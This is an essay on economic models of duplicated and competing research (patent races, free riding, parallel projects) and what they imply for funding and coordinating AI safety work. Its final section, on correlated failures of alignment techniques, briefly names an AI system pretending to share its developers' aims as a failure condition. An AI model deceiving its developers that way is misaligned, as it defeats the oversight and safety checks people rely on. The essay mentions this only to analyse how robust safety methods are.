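# Economic models of duplicated research and what they imply for AI safety work

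## Why competing researchers can do both too much and too little

Since the 1960s, economists have modelled what happens when several organisations can work on the same problem and none of them directs the others. In these models, mostly built with patents and industrial laboratories in mind, organisations may together spend too much on a problem because the reward goes to whoever finishes first, or too little because others can use a result without paying for it. Both failures can arise in AI safety research, where a few large companies and many smaller groups work on overlapping problems.

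The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with extra protections because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that three such companies each need a method for spotting and blocking dangerous requests, and that the method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $15 million to each of them. If each company develops it in secret, each comes out $5 million ahead and so has good reason to go on. But together they spend $30 million on something that one team could have supplied to all three for $10 million.

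Now suppose whichever company develops the method publishes it. A company that pays for the work still gains $5 million, but a company that lets another pay gains the full $15 million. All three may therefore wait, which delays the safeguard. If the method is worth only $8 million to each company, no company acting alone will pay the $10 million cost, and the method may never be developed, even though the three together would gain $24 million from it.

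This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. Duplication means two or more teams working on the same result without sharing their work. The private return is what a research result is worth to whoever pays for it, here $15 million in the first version. The social return is what the result is worth to everyone, which is $45 million if all three companies use it, and more if we count the people a weapon might have harmed. Appropriability (g) is the share of the social value that the discoverer can capture, from 0 to 1. Counting only the companies' gains, it is one third when one company pays and all three benefit. Spillover (β) is the share of one organisation's research that others can use without paying, from 0 if the organisation keeps everything secret to 1 if it publishes everything. Free riding means spending less on something because others' spending already provides it. *Reasons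 for public support of research and development* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 1998) links it directly to spillovers, because when one firm improves a product or process, other firms free-ride on the discovery.

Appropriability and spillover need not add up to one. A company can keep a method entirely to itself and still capture only part of its value, because customers and the public get the rest.

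### Why markets underfund research

Any number of people can use the same idea, whereas a tonne of coal can be burned only once. Economists call goods like ideas nonrival. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's study of American government support for computing research, borrows Thomas Jefferson's image of a man who lights his candle from another's without dimming it. Teaching someone to use an idea may cost money, but it doesn't use the idea up. Ideas are also hard to keep from others. A firm can hide its method, but a product that does something new shows that the thing is possible, which is a large step towards working out how, and employees take what they know to their next job. Markets handle goods with both properties badly, because markets work well when each user bears the cost of their own use, and one more use of an idea costs almost nothing.

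Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, two economists at the RAND Corporation, developed the classic account of research spending. Nelson's 1959 paper, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, dealt with research that has no specific application in view. Such research often proves useful in unexpected fields, so the firm that pays for it is frequently not the firm that benefits. A company with many product lines is better placed, since a discovery is likely to suit one of them. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) repeats Nelson's example of Du Pont, which let the chemist Wallace Carothers explore a new field without a practical objective because it believed any breakthrough there would be worth something to the company. His research led to nylon. Most firms have a narrower range of products than Du Pont, and Nelson thought they would also be held back by their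 dislike of risk and the long wait before basic research earns anything.

He also saw that research advances fastest when findings circulate freely, while a firm usually profits from a finding by restricting who can use it. No arrangement fully removes this conflict. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson recalled arguing that basic research generally belongs in universities and public laboratories because they are much more used to making their findings public.

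Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) argues that perfect competition would produce too little invention, partly because information is indivisible. Finding it costs the same whether one person uses it or a million do, so once it exists the efficient price is the cost of passing it on, which may be almost zero. The discoverer can't recover the cost of the search at that price, but any higher price excludes some people who would have benefited. The more fully a firm succeeds in charging for its discovery, the more the discovery is underused.

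Inappropriability, Arrow's word for a discoverer's inability to capture the full value of a result, makes things worse. He imagined a researcher who finds that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason ought to pay the researcher something, as should a second inventor whom the finding prompts to test chemically related metals, and everyone who benefits from what the second inventor finds. No patent law could provide for all these payments. Selling the information privately is also hard, because a buyer cannot judge its value until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing. The developer of the safeguard in the opening case would have the same problem, because its staff could not convince another company that the method works without explaining a good part of how.

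Research is also risky, because nobody can predict its output from its inputs. Firms that dislike risk will avoid research unless they can pass the risk to someone else. Insurance does not help much, since a policy that paid out whenever a project failed would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, but Arrow considered this only an imperfect solution. He expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research, whose output is used mainly in other research.

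Arrow also compared the incentive to invent under monopoly and competition. Suppose that an invention would let whoever controls it earn $100 million, and that a monopolist already earns $40 million from the existing technology. The monopolist gains only $60 million by inventing, while an outside inventor who can license the invention to a competitive industry gains the whole $100 million. Monopoly thus weakens the incentive to invent, and even the outsider's larger reward never exceeds the benefit to society. Nelson's argument partly conflicts with this, because the big diversified firms he thought best able to use basic research may also hold monopolies in several markets. Arrow conceded that a monopolist might find it easier to capture the value of a result.

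Nelson later came to think that both papers had oversimplified uncertainty. Researchers often cannot estimate an approach's chance of success because they have not imagined the approach yet. This objection applies to nearly every model in this literature, since the models usually give each team a known chance of success. It casts more doubt on any precise figure for how much research is enough than on the direction of Nelson's and Arrow's conclusions.

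### Nobody owns an undiscovered result

In Arrow's calculation, a single inventor weighs what an invention will earn against what it will cost, and nobody else is looking for the same thing. Competition adds pressure to spend more, which is easiest to understand through the economics of fishing.

Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation of fisheries reflected the fact that the sea, as common property, yields no economic rent (surplus over the cost of fishing). To see how the surplus disappears, suppose that running a boat for a season costs as much as 5 tonnes of fish, and that more boats catch more fish in total but fewer each.

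| Boats | Total catch (tonnes) | Catch per boat | Total catch less cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 19 | 6.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

A single owner of the fishing ground would send out two boats. With open access, a third skipper joins because he will land 6.3 tonnes at a cost of 5. His boat adds only 3 tonnes to the total, and the first two boats would have caught the other 3.3 tonnes without him. Boats keep joining until there are four, at which point each just covers its costs and no surplus is left.

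A patent gives rights over an invention only once somebody has made it, so until then anyone may search for it. A team deciding whether to join the search counts its whole chance of finishing first, even though part of that chance comes at the expense of teams already at work, one of which might have found the result anyway. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2017) attribute excessive entry into high-return areas of research to this lack of property rights in unsolved problems. The National Research Council gives prescription drugs as the usual example, where companies spend billions on the next blockbuster and little on products with less commercial value. It adds that rivals also spend too much on speed, because reaching the patent office a week early can be worth far more to a firm than getting the invention a week early is to the public.

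An extra research team can be more wasteful than an extra fishing boat, because a fourth discovery of the same result may be worth nothing, while a fourth boat's catch is still food. But an extra team can also make it more likely that somebody finds the result, or finds it sooner, and that part of its effort is not wasted. Arrow also thought that one attempt at each problem was not enough. Early in a line of research, when nobody can tell which approach is best, he thought it important to start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as evidence came in.

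The economist Pankaj Tandon wrote in the introduction to a 1983 paper on rivalry in research that inventors do too little when they capture only part of the value of their work, and too much when they draw on a common pool of possible discoveries. The two errors may offset each other in the total amount of research and still leave the wrong things being studied. Akcigit and colleagues find this pattern in French data. They fitted a model of the whole economy to 13,708 yearly observations of firms from 2000 to 2006, and estimate that firms ignore 68% of the benefit that basic research in one industry brings to others. A planner who counted this benefit would devote only slightly more resources to research overall, but would move effort from applied research, where competing firms already do too much, to basic research. The best subsidy in the model covers 49% of the cost of basic research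 and 11% of the cost of applied research. A uniform subsidy helps little because it also encourages more applied research.

These percentages depend on the structure of the model. When the economists removed basic research from it, the best policy switched to discouraging research. Whether there is too much or too little research can therefore depend on which kinds are grouped together. The National Research Council, citing work by Charles Jones and John Williams, still judged that private markets on balance spend too little on new knowledge. It also warned that competition distorts the choice of topics, with rivals pursuing similar strategies and duplicating one another's work in some areas while other areas of high social value get little attention.

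### Who does AI safety research, and for what reward

AI safety research is work intended to make harm from AI systems less likely or less severe. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse, and methods for monitoring systems in use. Alignment research is the part concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Interpretability, a subfield of alignment, is the study of how the internal workings of AI models produce their outputs. The boundary between basic and applied work is blurred here, as it is in much of computer science. Nelson listed computer science among the fields where researchers seek deep understanding and practical solutions together.

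Several kinds of organisation are involved. For example, the people who wrote, reviewed and administered the report by Bengio and colleagues come from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, universities such as Montréal, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon, non-profits such as LawZero, and the British government's AI Security Institute.

Few organisations doing AI safety research fit the firm in the economists' models, which maximises profit and loses when a rival makes a discovery first. A non-profit that wants fewer catastrophes should value someone else's discovery as much as its own, and should leave a problem that others are about to solve. In practice, its staff need grants and reputations, which come more easily from their own results. University researchers can race without a patent at stake, because credit goes to whoever publishes first, but publication then lets everyone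 else use the result. A government institute has a public mandate and no product to sell.

Companies come closest to the model, but even a company that cares only about profit may gain when a competitor adopts its safety method, because a serious accident at one AI company could lead to lost trust and new regulation for all of them. That gives the company a reason to share its findings, but not to fund research that a competitor would otherwise have funded. Many employees also care about safety for its own sake, and Arrow had already noted how much research depends on motives other than money.

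Even an organisation that does not want to race can repeat work that a company has done in secret, or neglect a problem because it wrongly believes someone else is working on it. The pressures towards too much and too little research also vary in strength with the type of work. A company may recover much of the cost of a safeguard that customers require before they buy, while a finding about why AI systems deceive people may help every developer but earn its discoverer little. Which kinds of safety research attract too many teams, and which are neglected because each team waits for another to pay for them?

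## The race to be first and the value of an earlier answer

Whether a problem attracts too many teams depends on how the reward for solving it compares with what each team adds. In a race, the reward can be much larger than the winner's contribution. Suppose that in March one company finds a way to block dangerous requests, and that a rival would have found the same method in June. The first company may win every customer who wants the safeguard, but the public gains only three months of protection. Acceleration value is the value of having a result earlier than it would otherwise have come, and it is often much smaller than the value of the result itself.

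In *Economic Foundations of Intellectual Property Rights*, the economist Joseph Stiglitz (2008) applies this reasoning to his own work on markets where some people know more than others. He says somebody else would almost surely have made similar discoveries, perhaps the next day or perhaps ten years later, so his contribution was only that they came sooner. A patent, however, gives whoever comes first the entire value of the invention. His main example is the human genome. By the early 1990s a large international effort seemed likely to decode it within a few years, yet private firms spent heavily to get there slightly sooner, because the first to identify a gene could patent it. Myriad patented a gene linked to breast cancer, and the test for it cost several thousand dollars. Stiglitz thinks the public gained very little from the extra speed and paid a good deal for it.

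### Early knowledge and early settlers

Economists had worked out two versions of this argument by the early 1970s. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, started from knowledge that everyone will eventually have, such as next year's weather. In his example, each person will own 200 units of corn if the future turns out well and 80 if it turns out badly, and people can trade claims on either outcome in advance. Someone who learns privately that the good outcome is coming can sell his claims on the bad one, which he knows are worthless, and end up with 333 units instead of 200. Nobody has grown more corn, so other people have lost what he gained. If everyone heard the news at once, prices would adjust and nobody would be better off. A forecast can therefore be worth paying for privately even when it is worth nothing to the community. It is useful to the community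 when people can change what they produce in response, though the private reward may still be too large.

Hirshleifer distinguished this foreknowledge from discovery, which reveals something that would stay unknown unless somebody worked to find it. But to any one person the two look much alike, since somebody else may make the discovery anyway. He also pointed out that an inventor can profit without a patent. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, spent years trying, largely without success, to stop people copying it, when he could have speculated on cotton prices and on land suited to cotton. Such profits come from other traders, so they have no fixed relation to the value of the invention, and Hirshleifer concluded that they might overpay inventors or pay them far too little.

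Barzel (1968), in *Optimal timing of innovations*, studied when innovation happens. Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, retells the argument with farmland. A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West, they would earn 200 in some future year, rising by 10 each year after that. The best time to settle the plot is the year it would earn 200. But if the first settler owns the land, somebody will settle a year early and accept 190 to secure the later gains, and somebody else will settle a year before that and accept 180. At a discount rate of 10%, the winner arrives ten years early, when the plot earns 100, and the early losses cancel out everything the land will later yield above the farmer's eastern income.

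Barzel assumed that an innovator captures the full social benefit, which he called a "quite strong" assumption. Without it, he found that innovation might come too early or too late. Abramowicz, in *Patent Auctions*, considers delay the more common danger, because innovators can usually capture only a small share of the social benefit. Racing may also help the public in a way Barzel's argument leaves out. Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, argues that competition for patents limits monopoly profits, since a patent that starts earlier also expires earlier. This benefit disappears when a company keeps its method secret, because a secret has no expiry date.

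### How a race draws in too many teams

Barzel's settlers know exactly what the land will earn and when, but researchers do not know when they will finish. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) therefore makes the finishing date random. Each of n identical firms pays a sum at the start to buy an arrival rate (h), the chance per year that it finds the result if it has not already done so. With an arrival rate of 0.5 a year, a firm has about a 4% chance of success each month and waits two years on average. The first firm to finish takes the whole prize.

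A firm's chance of winning is its own arrival rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates, so three equal firms each win one race in three. Each firm decides how much to spend by weighing its chance of winning the prize against the cost, taking its rivals' efforts as given. When at least two firms are already racing, another entrant makes each of them spend less, because each is less likely to win. The combined arrival rate of all the firms still rises, so the result comes sooner on average.

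Loury found two kinds of waste. For any given number of firms, each spends more than it would if they all decided together, and too many firms join, as too many skippers did in the fishing example. Free entry assumes that firms keep joining until the expected gain from joining is zero. If the first dollar a firm spends always buys the most progress, there is no limit to entry. If a firm must reach a certain size before it works well, entry stops at a finite number, with every firm smaller than its most efficient size.

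In Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), a firm instead pays a fixed sum at the start and then a running cost until somebody succeeds, and a new rival makes every firm spend faster. This happens because a firm that wins today gives up its place in a race it might have won later anyway. More rivals make that place worth less, so the firm gains more by winning today.

To compare the two versions, suppose the prize is $100 million, the discount rate is 10%, an arrival rate of 1 a year costs $25 million, and doubling that rate quadruples the cost. In the second version, the $25 million is a yearly cost, and we can leave out the fixed sum.

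| Firms | Each pays once, at the start | Each pays per year until one wins | Expected total per firm when paying yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.4 million | $47 million | $16.5 million |
| 3 | $10.8 million | $65 million | $13.1 million |
| 4 | $9.1 million | $74 million | $10.6 million |

Firms that pay yearly spend more each year as rivals join, but the race ends so much sooner that each expects to spend less in total. At least in this example, the two models differ more in how fast firms spend than in how much they spend overall. Loury's two kinds of waste remain under Lee and Wilde's assumptions.

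A safety team that must commit to a large computing contract before it starts is like one of Loury's firms. A team whose main cost is salaries is closer to a firm in Lee and Wilde's model, as long as it hears when a rival has finished. If the rival keeps its result secret, the team keeps paying salaries after the race is over.

Haddock cites more general models by Dale Mortensen and by Partha Dasgupta and Stiglitz in which rewarding whoever comes first also seems rarely to be the best rule. Dasgupta and Stiglitz's 1980 paper, *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, adds that competition in research may not lead to competition in selling the product, since a monopoly can sometimes last even when patents are the only formal barrier to entry.

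### What one more team adds

A simpler race, in which every team has the same fixed arrival rate, shows how far private and social returns can diverge. Suppose that a result is worth V to everyone and that its discoverer captures gV, where g is appropriability. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the discount rate plus the yearly chance that the result comes too late to matter. Together, n teams find the result at a rate of nh, and its expected value today is nhV/(ρ + nh). Each team has an equal chance of winning, so the nth team's expected private gain, before its costs, is

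ghV/(ρ + nh).

Its social contribution depends on what would have happened without it. When the nth team wins, the other n − 1 teams are still searching and would have found the result later, at a combined rate of (n − 1)h. At the moment of the win, that later discovery is worth (n − 1)hV/(ρ + (n − 1)h). Subtracting this from V leaves the acceleration value of the win, ρV/(ρ + (n − 1)h). If we put this in place of the prize gV in the formula for the private gain, we get the nth team's social contribution:

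hρV/((ρ + nh)(ρ + (n − 1)h)).

The private gain therefore exceeds the social contribution whenever g is greater than ρ/(ρ + (n − 1)h). If a team has no rivals, n = 1 and the threshold is 1, so the team never gains more than it contributes.

Suppose h is 0.5. Two teams then take 12 months on average to find the result, and three take 8. The third team wins one race in three, and each win saves an average of 12 months, so adding the team saves four months on average. If ρ is 0.1, the threshold for g is 0.09, so a third team that would capture more than 9% of the result's value expects to gain more than it contributes. The table gives the amounts for a result worth $100 million when the winner captures all of it.

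| Teams | Average wait | Last team adds (ρ = 0.1) | Last team expects (ρ = 0.1) | Last team adds (ρ = 1) | Last team expects (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | $83.3 million | $83.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |
| 2 | 12 months | $7.6 million | $45.5 million | $16.7 million | $25.0 million |
| 3 | 8 months | $2.8 million | $31.3 million | $10.0 million | $20.0 million |
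| 4 | 6 months | $1.5 million | $23.8 million | $6.7 million | $16.7 million |

Suppose that each team costs $5 million to set up and nothing to run. When ρ is 0.1, only the first two teams add more value than they cost. But if the winner keeps the full value of the result, 19 teams will join. They will spend $95 million in total on a result with an expected value of $99 million, leaving a surplus of $4 million, whereas two teams would leave $81 million. If the winner keeps only a tenth of the value, just one team will join, which is one too few. The same problem can attract far too many teams or too few, depending on how much of the value the winner can keep.

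### Why a near deadline makes an extra team less wasteful

Some safety results are useful only if they arrive in time. For example, a test for a dangerous capability may be of little use once the model it was meant for has been released and copied. Such a deadline raises ρ in the formulas. If the discount rate is 5%, a ρ of 0.1 corresponds to a deadline on average 20 years away, and a ρ of 1 to one about a year away.

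With ρ at 1, the threshold for a third team rises from 0.09 to 0.5. A team that would capture 30% of the value now contributes more than it expects to gain, whereas under the distant deadline it would gain more than three times what it contributes. The third team saves four months on average in both cases, but when the deadline is about a year away, a delay can easily mean that the result is never used.

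The best number of $5 million teams also rises, from two to four. If the winner captures everything, 18 teams join, which is still far too many. If the winner captures a tenth, nobody joins, because even a team with no rivals expects only $3.3 million. A near deadline therefore makes duplication less wasteful, but it can leave a result undiscovered if its finder would capture little of its value.

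These conclusions also hold when the deadline is known. If everyone knows that the result will be useless after exactly one year, and we ignore discounting, a third team raises the chance of success from 63% to 78%, and the threshold for g is 0.56. But a third team can start too late to be worthwhile. If the deadline is about a month away on average (ρ is roughly 12), the team's contribution is 92% of its private gain even if the winner captures everything, but that contribution is only $3.4 million, less than the team costs.

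All of this assumes that an earlier result is good, which is reasonable for a safeguard but may be false in a race to build advanced AI.

### Credit for a result that was coming anyway

A team that finds something a rival would soon have found deserves credit for the months gained. Suppose a monitoring method prevents $3 million of harm a month, and a rival would have found it four months later. The first team's work was then worth $12 million, no matter how many years the method stays in use.

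It is hard to find out how long the rival would have taken. Stiglitz thinks this is generally impossible, which is one reason patents reward inventors so crudely. The date of a rival's paper is some evidence, but the rival may have hurried after hearing of the first team's result, or given up and published nothing.

Judging a result is also different from judging the decision to work on it. A team that beats its rival by two weeks has saved two weeks, even if it could have expected a win to save a year. The losing team has saved no time, but if the teams were equally good, its decision to join was as sensible as the winner's. In the three-team race, each team's presence brought the expected date forward by four months.

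The teams' credits, measured this way, do not add up to the value of the result. With the distant deadline, each of the three teams contributes $2.8 million to a result with an expected value of $94 million. A funder deciding whether to drop one team should use the smaller figure, but a funder that pays for all three would lose the whole $94 million by abandoning the problem.

### Learning, different answers and more than one winner

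The formulas assume constant arrival rates, so a team in its third year of work is no closer to an answer than a team in its first week. If every team stops as soon as one succeeds, three teams take 8 months on average where one team would take 24. Both approaches use 24 team-months on average, so the extra teams need no additional resources beyond those used to set them up. Real research usually involves learning that each team must repeat for itself, so duplication takes more resources than the formulas imply.

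Learning also affects who stays in the race. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm's chance of success depends on how long it has been working. If two firms would both lose money by racing all the way to a discovery, the smallest head start is enough to keep the second firm out. Teams may also slow down or pause while they wait for the results of earlier work. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) found that when results lag behind investment, competitors alternate between periods of falling investment and periods of none. Without that delay, they invest at a constant rate until they become too doubtful that the innovation is possible, and then stop for good.

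Another assumption is that every team would find the same thing, but a second safety team may find a better method or show that the first one fails. Even when two teams pursue the same invention, which one wins can affect the direction of later work as well as the date of the first result. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found that patent races are common, particularly in information technology, and that winners do more follow-on research, which also stays closer to the original patent.

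Finally, the formulas allow only one winner. A company that develops a safeguard in secret can use it in its own products even if a competitor got there first, so it may have little reason to hurry and may still repeat the competitor's work. Where the losers can copy the winner's result, they lose less by coming second, and competing teams will no longer necessarily spend too much.

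## When several attempts at the same problem are useful

In the race models, every team is looking for the same result, and an extra team only makes it arrive sooner. But often nobody knows which approach will work, and an extra team may find something all the others would have missed. Tandon's *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* (1983) uses a simple probability model to work out the number of attempts worth making in that situation and the number that competing firms will make.

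### Choosing blindly among lines of research

Suppose there are N possible lines of research, of which S are fruitful, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. Each team pays c to try one line, which it picks at random. A fruitful line yields a discovery worth 1 to society, however many teams try it. Whichever team makes the discovery captures a share g of its value, and all the teams on a line are equally likely to be that team. With n teams, the chance that nobody tries a particular line is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, so the expected value of everything they find is

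S[1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ].

The nth team adds to this only if its line is fruitful and nobody else has chosen it. Its expected contribution is therefore

(S/N)(1 − 1/N)ⁿ⁻¹,

and society gains from further attempts until this falls below c. The team itself cares about its expected reward, which is an equal share of what all the teams together capture. Free entry brings that share down to the cost of an attempt:

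gS[1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ]/n = c.

Suppose 5 of 20 research lines are fruitful and each attempt costs 0.05 of the value of a discovery, or $5 million if a discovery is worth $100 million. The first team has a one in four chance of success, so it adds 0.25 of a discovery on average. After 31 teams have chosen, the 32nd has about a 20% chance of picking a line that nobody has tried, so it adds 0.051. A 33rd would add 0.048, which is less than it costs, so the best number of uncoordinated attempts is 32. On average they cover about 16 of the 20 lines. About half the attempts are therefore repeats, but dropping any one team would lose slightly more than it saved.

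But if discoverers capture the full value, each of the 32 teams expects a reward of 0.126, two and a half times its cost, so more teams will enter. The table shows how many enter at different values of g.

| Share captured (g) | Teams that enter | Lines covered | Value found less cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.40 | 32 | 16.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.70 | 67 | 19.4 | 1.5 |
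| 1.00 | 99 | 19.9 | 0.02 |

Tandon's Proposition 1 divides the values of g into three ranges. When g is below cN/S, which is 0.20 here, even a team working alone would lose money, so nobody enters. (The boundary is 0.195 if we allow fractions of a team.) Between that boundary and about 0.40, some teams enter, but too few. Above 0.40, too many enter, and at g = 1 they use up nearly all the social gain.

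There can therefore be too many teams even when a discoverer loses more than half the value of its work to other people, so large spillovers alone do not prove that a field needs more researchers. Tandon also found that when firms can discover different things, so many may enter that together they produce too much knowledge, even though each firm does less research than it should. In the example, increasing the number of teams from 32 to 99 raises the value of the discoveries by 0.94 but costs another 3.35.

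### What coordination can save

A planner who could assign one team to each line would need only 20 teams. They would make all five discoveries and leave a surplus of 4.0, compared with 2.4 when the best number of teams choose lines at random.

Choosing at random can also raise the number of attempts worth making when discoveries differ in value. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, simulated research as darts thrown at a board with 100 cells. A few cells paid far more than the rest, and hitting the same cell twice earned nothing extra. At $6,000 a throw, a player with perfect aim would throw 22 darts, while a player with no aim did best on average with 50. At $8,000 a throw, the best number was about 20 for both. Scherer warned that luck affected these results because they depended heavily on a few large payoffs.

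Real coordination may work less well than the planner's. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) shows that, in a model of competing firms, a merger reduces both duplication and the variety of projects firms develop, while fiercer competition increases variety. Merging two safety teams may therefore eliminate some approaches as well as repeated work.

Even a perfect planner would want some repetition if a team could fail on a fruitful line. Suppose a team succeeds on such a line 60% of the time. A second team on the same line then adds 0.06, which is more than it costs, but a third adds only 0.024, which is less. The surplus is 2.2 with two teams on every line, compared with 2.0 with one. The planner can raise it to 2.35 by waiting for the first results and sending a second team only where the first failed.

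Uncoordinated teams may do much worse than if they chose at random when they all favour the same lines, for example because those lines are fashionable or easy to publish. If 32 teams all work on five lines that are no better than the rest, they can expect to make 1.25 discoveries at a cost of 1.6, so they lose money overall. The best number of teams for five lines would be eight.

### Approaches that succeed or fail together

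Teams can also choose different approaches and still get similar results. Nelson's 1961 paper on parallel research, which Scherer recounts in detail, gives an example. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft, and building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the tests show the design is good, in which case developing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, development takes another $100 million and 50 months. If several prototypes turn out well, the air force develops only one.

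| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |

The second prototype saves more than it costs, because it makes an expensive final stage less likely. If the air force would pay $1 million to save a month, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded that we should be slow to condemn independent and competing efforts as wasteful.

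Nelson's figures assume that the designs' outcomes are unrelated. But if two designs share an untested idea about the wing, they may both turn out well or both turn out badly. The correlation between their outcomes measures this overlap, with 0 meaning they are unrelated and 1 meaning they always match. At a correlation of 1, the second prototype adds $10 million to the cost and saves no time. With Nelson's numbers, it stops paying for itself once the correlation exceeds about 0.17. If each month saved is worth $1 million, it remains worthwhile up to about 0.48.

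In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier study for the RAND Corporation, Nelson (1959) considered parallel projects most clearly justified when the technical advance is large, nobody is sure which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. The effort to build an atomic bomb met the first two conditions. American officials initially supported five ways of producing the bomb material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. Scherer notes that the apparent ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separation by centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and officials cancelled the production plant the following November.

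Scherer objects mainly that Nelson's example leaves out the option of trying designs one after another. An air force that builds a second prototype only if the first disappoints, and a third only if the second does, can expect to spend $80.4 million, less than under any of the parallel plans, but it will wait 65.7 months. Parallel attempts therefore mainly save time, which is worth more when each month of use brings large benefits.

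A mixture of simultaneous and successive attempts often works best. Scherer considered projects that each have a 1% chance of success, where a success would earn, every year, 25 times the cost of one project. If all the attempts must start together, the most profitable number is 108, with a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. If they can be spread over two years, and the second year's attempts are cancelled if one succeeds in the first, the most profitable plan has 174 attempts and an 83% chance of success. The second round raises profit substantially, but a third or fourth adds little. Successive rounds are even more useful if teams learn from earlier failures, which requires the earlier teams to report them.

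### When duplication lowers prices

Duplicated research can also benefit customers. In a 1984 paper on innovation and market structure, Tandon found that some duplication leaves more than one firm able to sell the product, and competition between them lowers the price.

Suppose a tool for monitoring AI systems costs each firm $15 million to develop and nothing to supply. In a standard model where each firm decides how much to sell, a single seller might charge so much that the tool creates only $150 million of value for the seller and its customers combined. With the same customers, two sellers would create $178 million, three $188 million and four $192 million. The second firm's research is worth its $15 million cost because it adds $28 million of value, but the third firm's adds only about $10 million. Four firms will still enter, because each can earn $16 million, which is more than it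 spends on research. After research costs, the public is slightly worse off than with a single seller.

If the first developer licensed its tool cheaply or published it, customers could have the same competition without other developers paying to build the tool again. Most safety research is not for sale, so the benefit of competition applies mainly to safeguards and tests that companies buy from one another.

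### Repetition as a check

Using most inventions, such as a lamp, shows whether they work. A safety claim is harder to judge. If a company tests an AI model and finds no dangerous flaw, the model may be safe or the test may be poor, and ordinary use may not reveal which until a flaw causes harm. A second test can therefore be valuable even if it also finds nothing, whereas in Tandon's economic model such a test would be pure waste.

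Suppose a test catches a certain kind of flaw 60% of the time. Three such tests, if independent, all miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch it 93.6% of the time. Three copies of one test, with the same blind spots, still catch it 60% of the time. If the three tests behave like copies in half of all cases and independently in the other half, they catch it 76.8% of the time.

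Clean results from several tests are much more reassuring when the tests are independent. If a model has a 20% chance of containing the flaw before testing, one clean test lowers the chance to 9%. Three independent clean tests lower it to 1.6%, but three copies of the same test leave it at 9%, even though the company can truthfully report that the model passed three tests.

Each additional independent test adds less than the one before. The second raises the chance of catching the flaw by 24 percentage points, the third by 9.6 and the fourth by 3.8. Whether another test is worthwhile depends on what a missed flaw would cost. If the cost is $100 million and the model has a 20% chance of containing the flaw, the third test is worth about $1.9 million. If the cost is $10 billion, it is worth $192 million. It therefore makes sense to repeat tests for catastrophic capabilities many more times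 than tests for minor faults.

More tests also bring more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, three independent tests will together flag about 27% of them. A company that delays a release after any alarm needs a way to investigate alarms, or it will be tempted to drop the test that raises the most.

Repeating a test exactly can still be useful, because a second team may find a programming error or fail to reproduce a result that depended on chance. But repeating the test won't reveal flaws that the procedure cannot detect.

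### How independent are the companies' attempts?

AI companies increasingly rely on several layers of protection, an approach known as defence in depth. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated tests. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, the system fails 10% of the time, so nine of the techniques add nothing.

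They then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail, such as an AI system that pretends to share its developers' aims, or a sudden jump in capability. Three of the techniques have almost the same weaknesses. The first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce the kind of outputs that people rate highly. The second uses an AI system for the rating, and the third, weak-to-strong generalisation, uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model. All three fit easily into companies' existing training methods, which makes them cheap but also exposes them to the same problems. Two companies using different techniques from this group may therefore have much less independent protection than they appear to.

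Other combinations looked better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. On Dung and Mai's chart, both techniques fail under only one of the seven conditions, when training for good behaviour carries over to new situations in dangerous ways. The chart records their judgement of where each technique might fail, not measured failure rates, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. The chart is stronger evidence that the common techniques share weaknesses than that any particular pair would be safe.

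Teams that use different methods can still overlap, because researchers who trained together, or who move from one company to another, are likely to bring similar ideas about which dangers to look for. Scherer similarly argued that when a single organisation runs several projects but favours certain broad approaches, it gets more duplicate successes and lower returns. A second team inside the same company may therefore be a weaker check than an outside team of equal skill.

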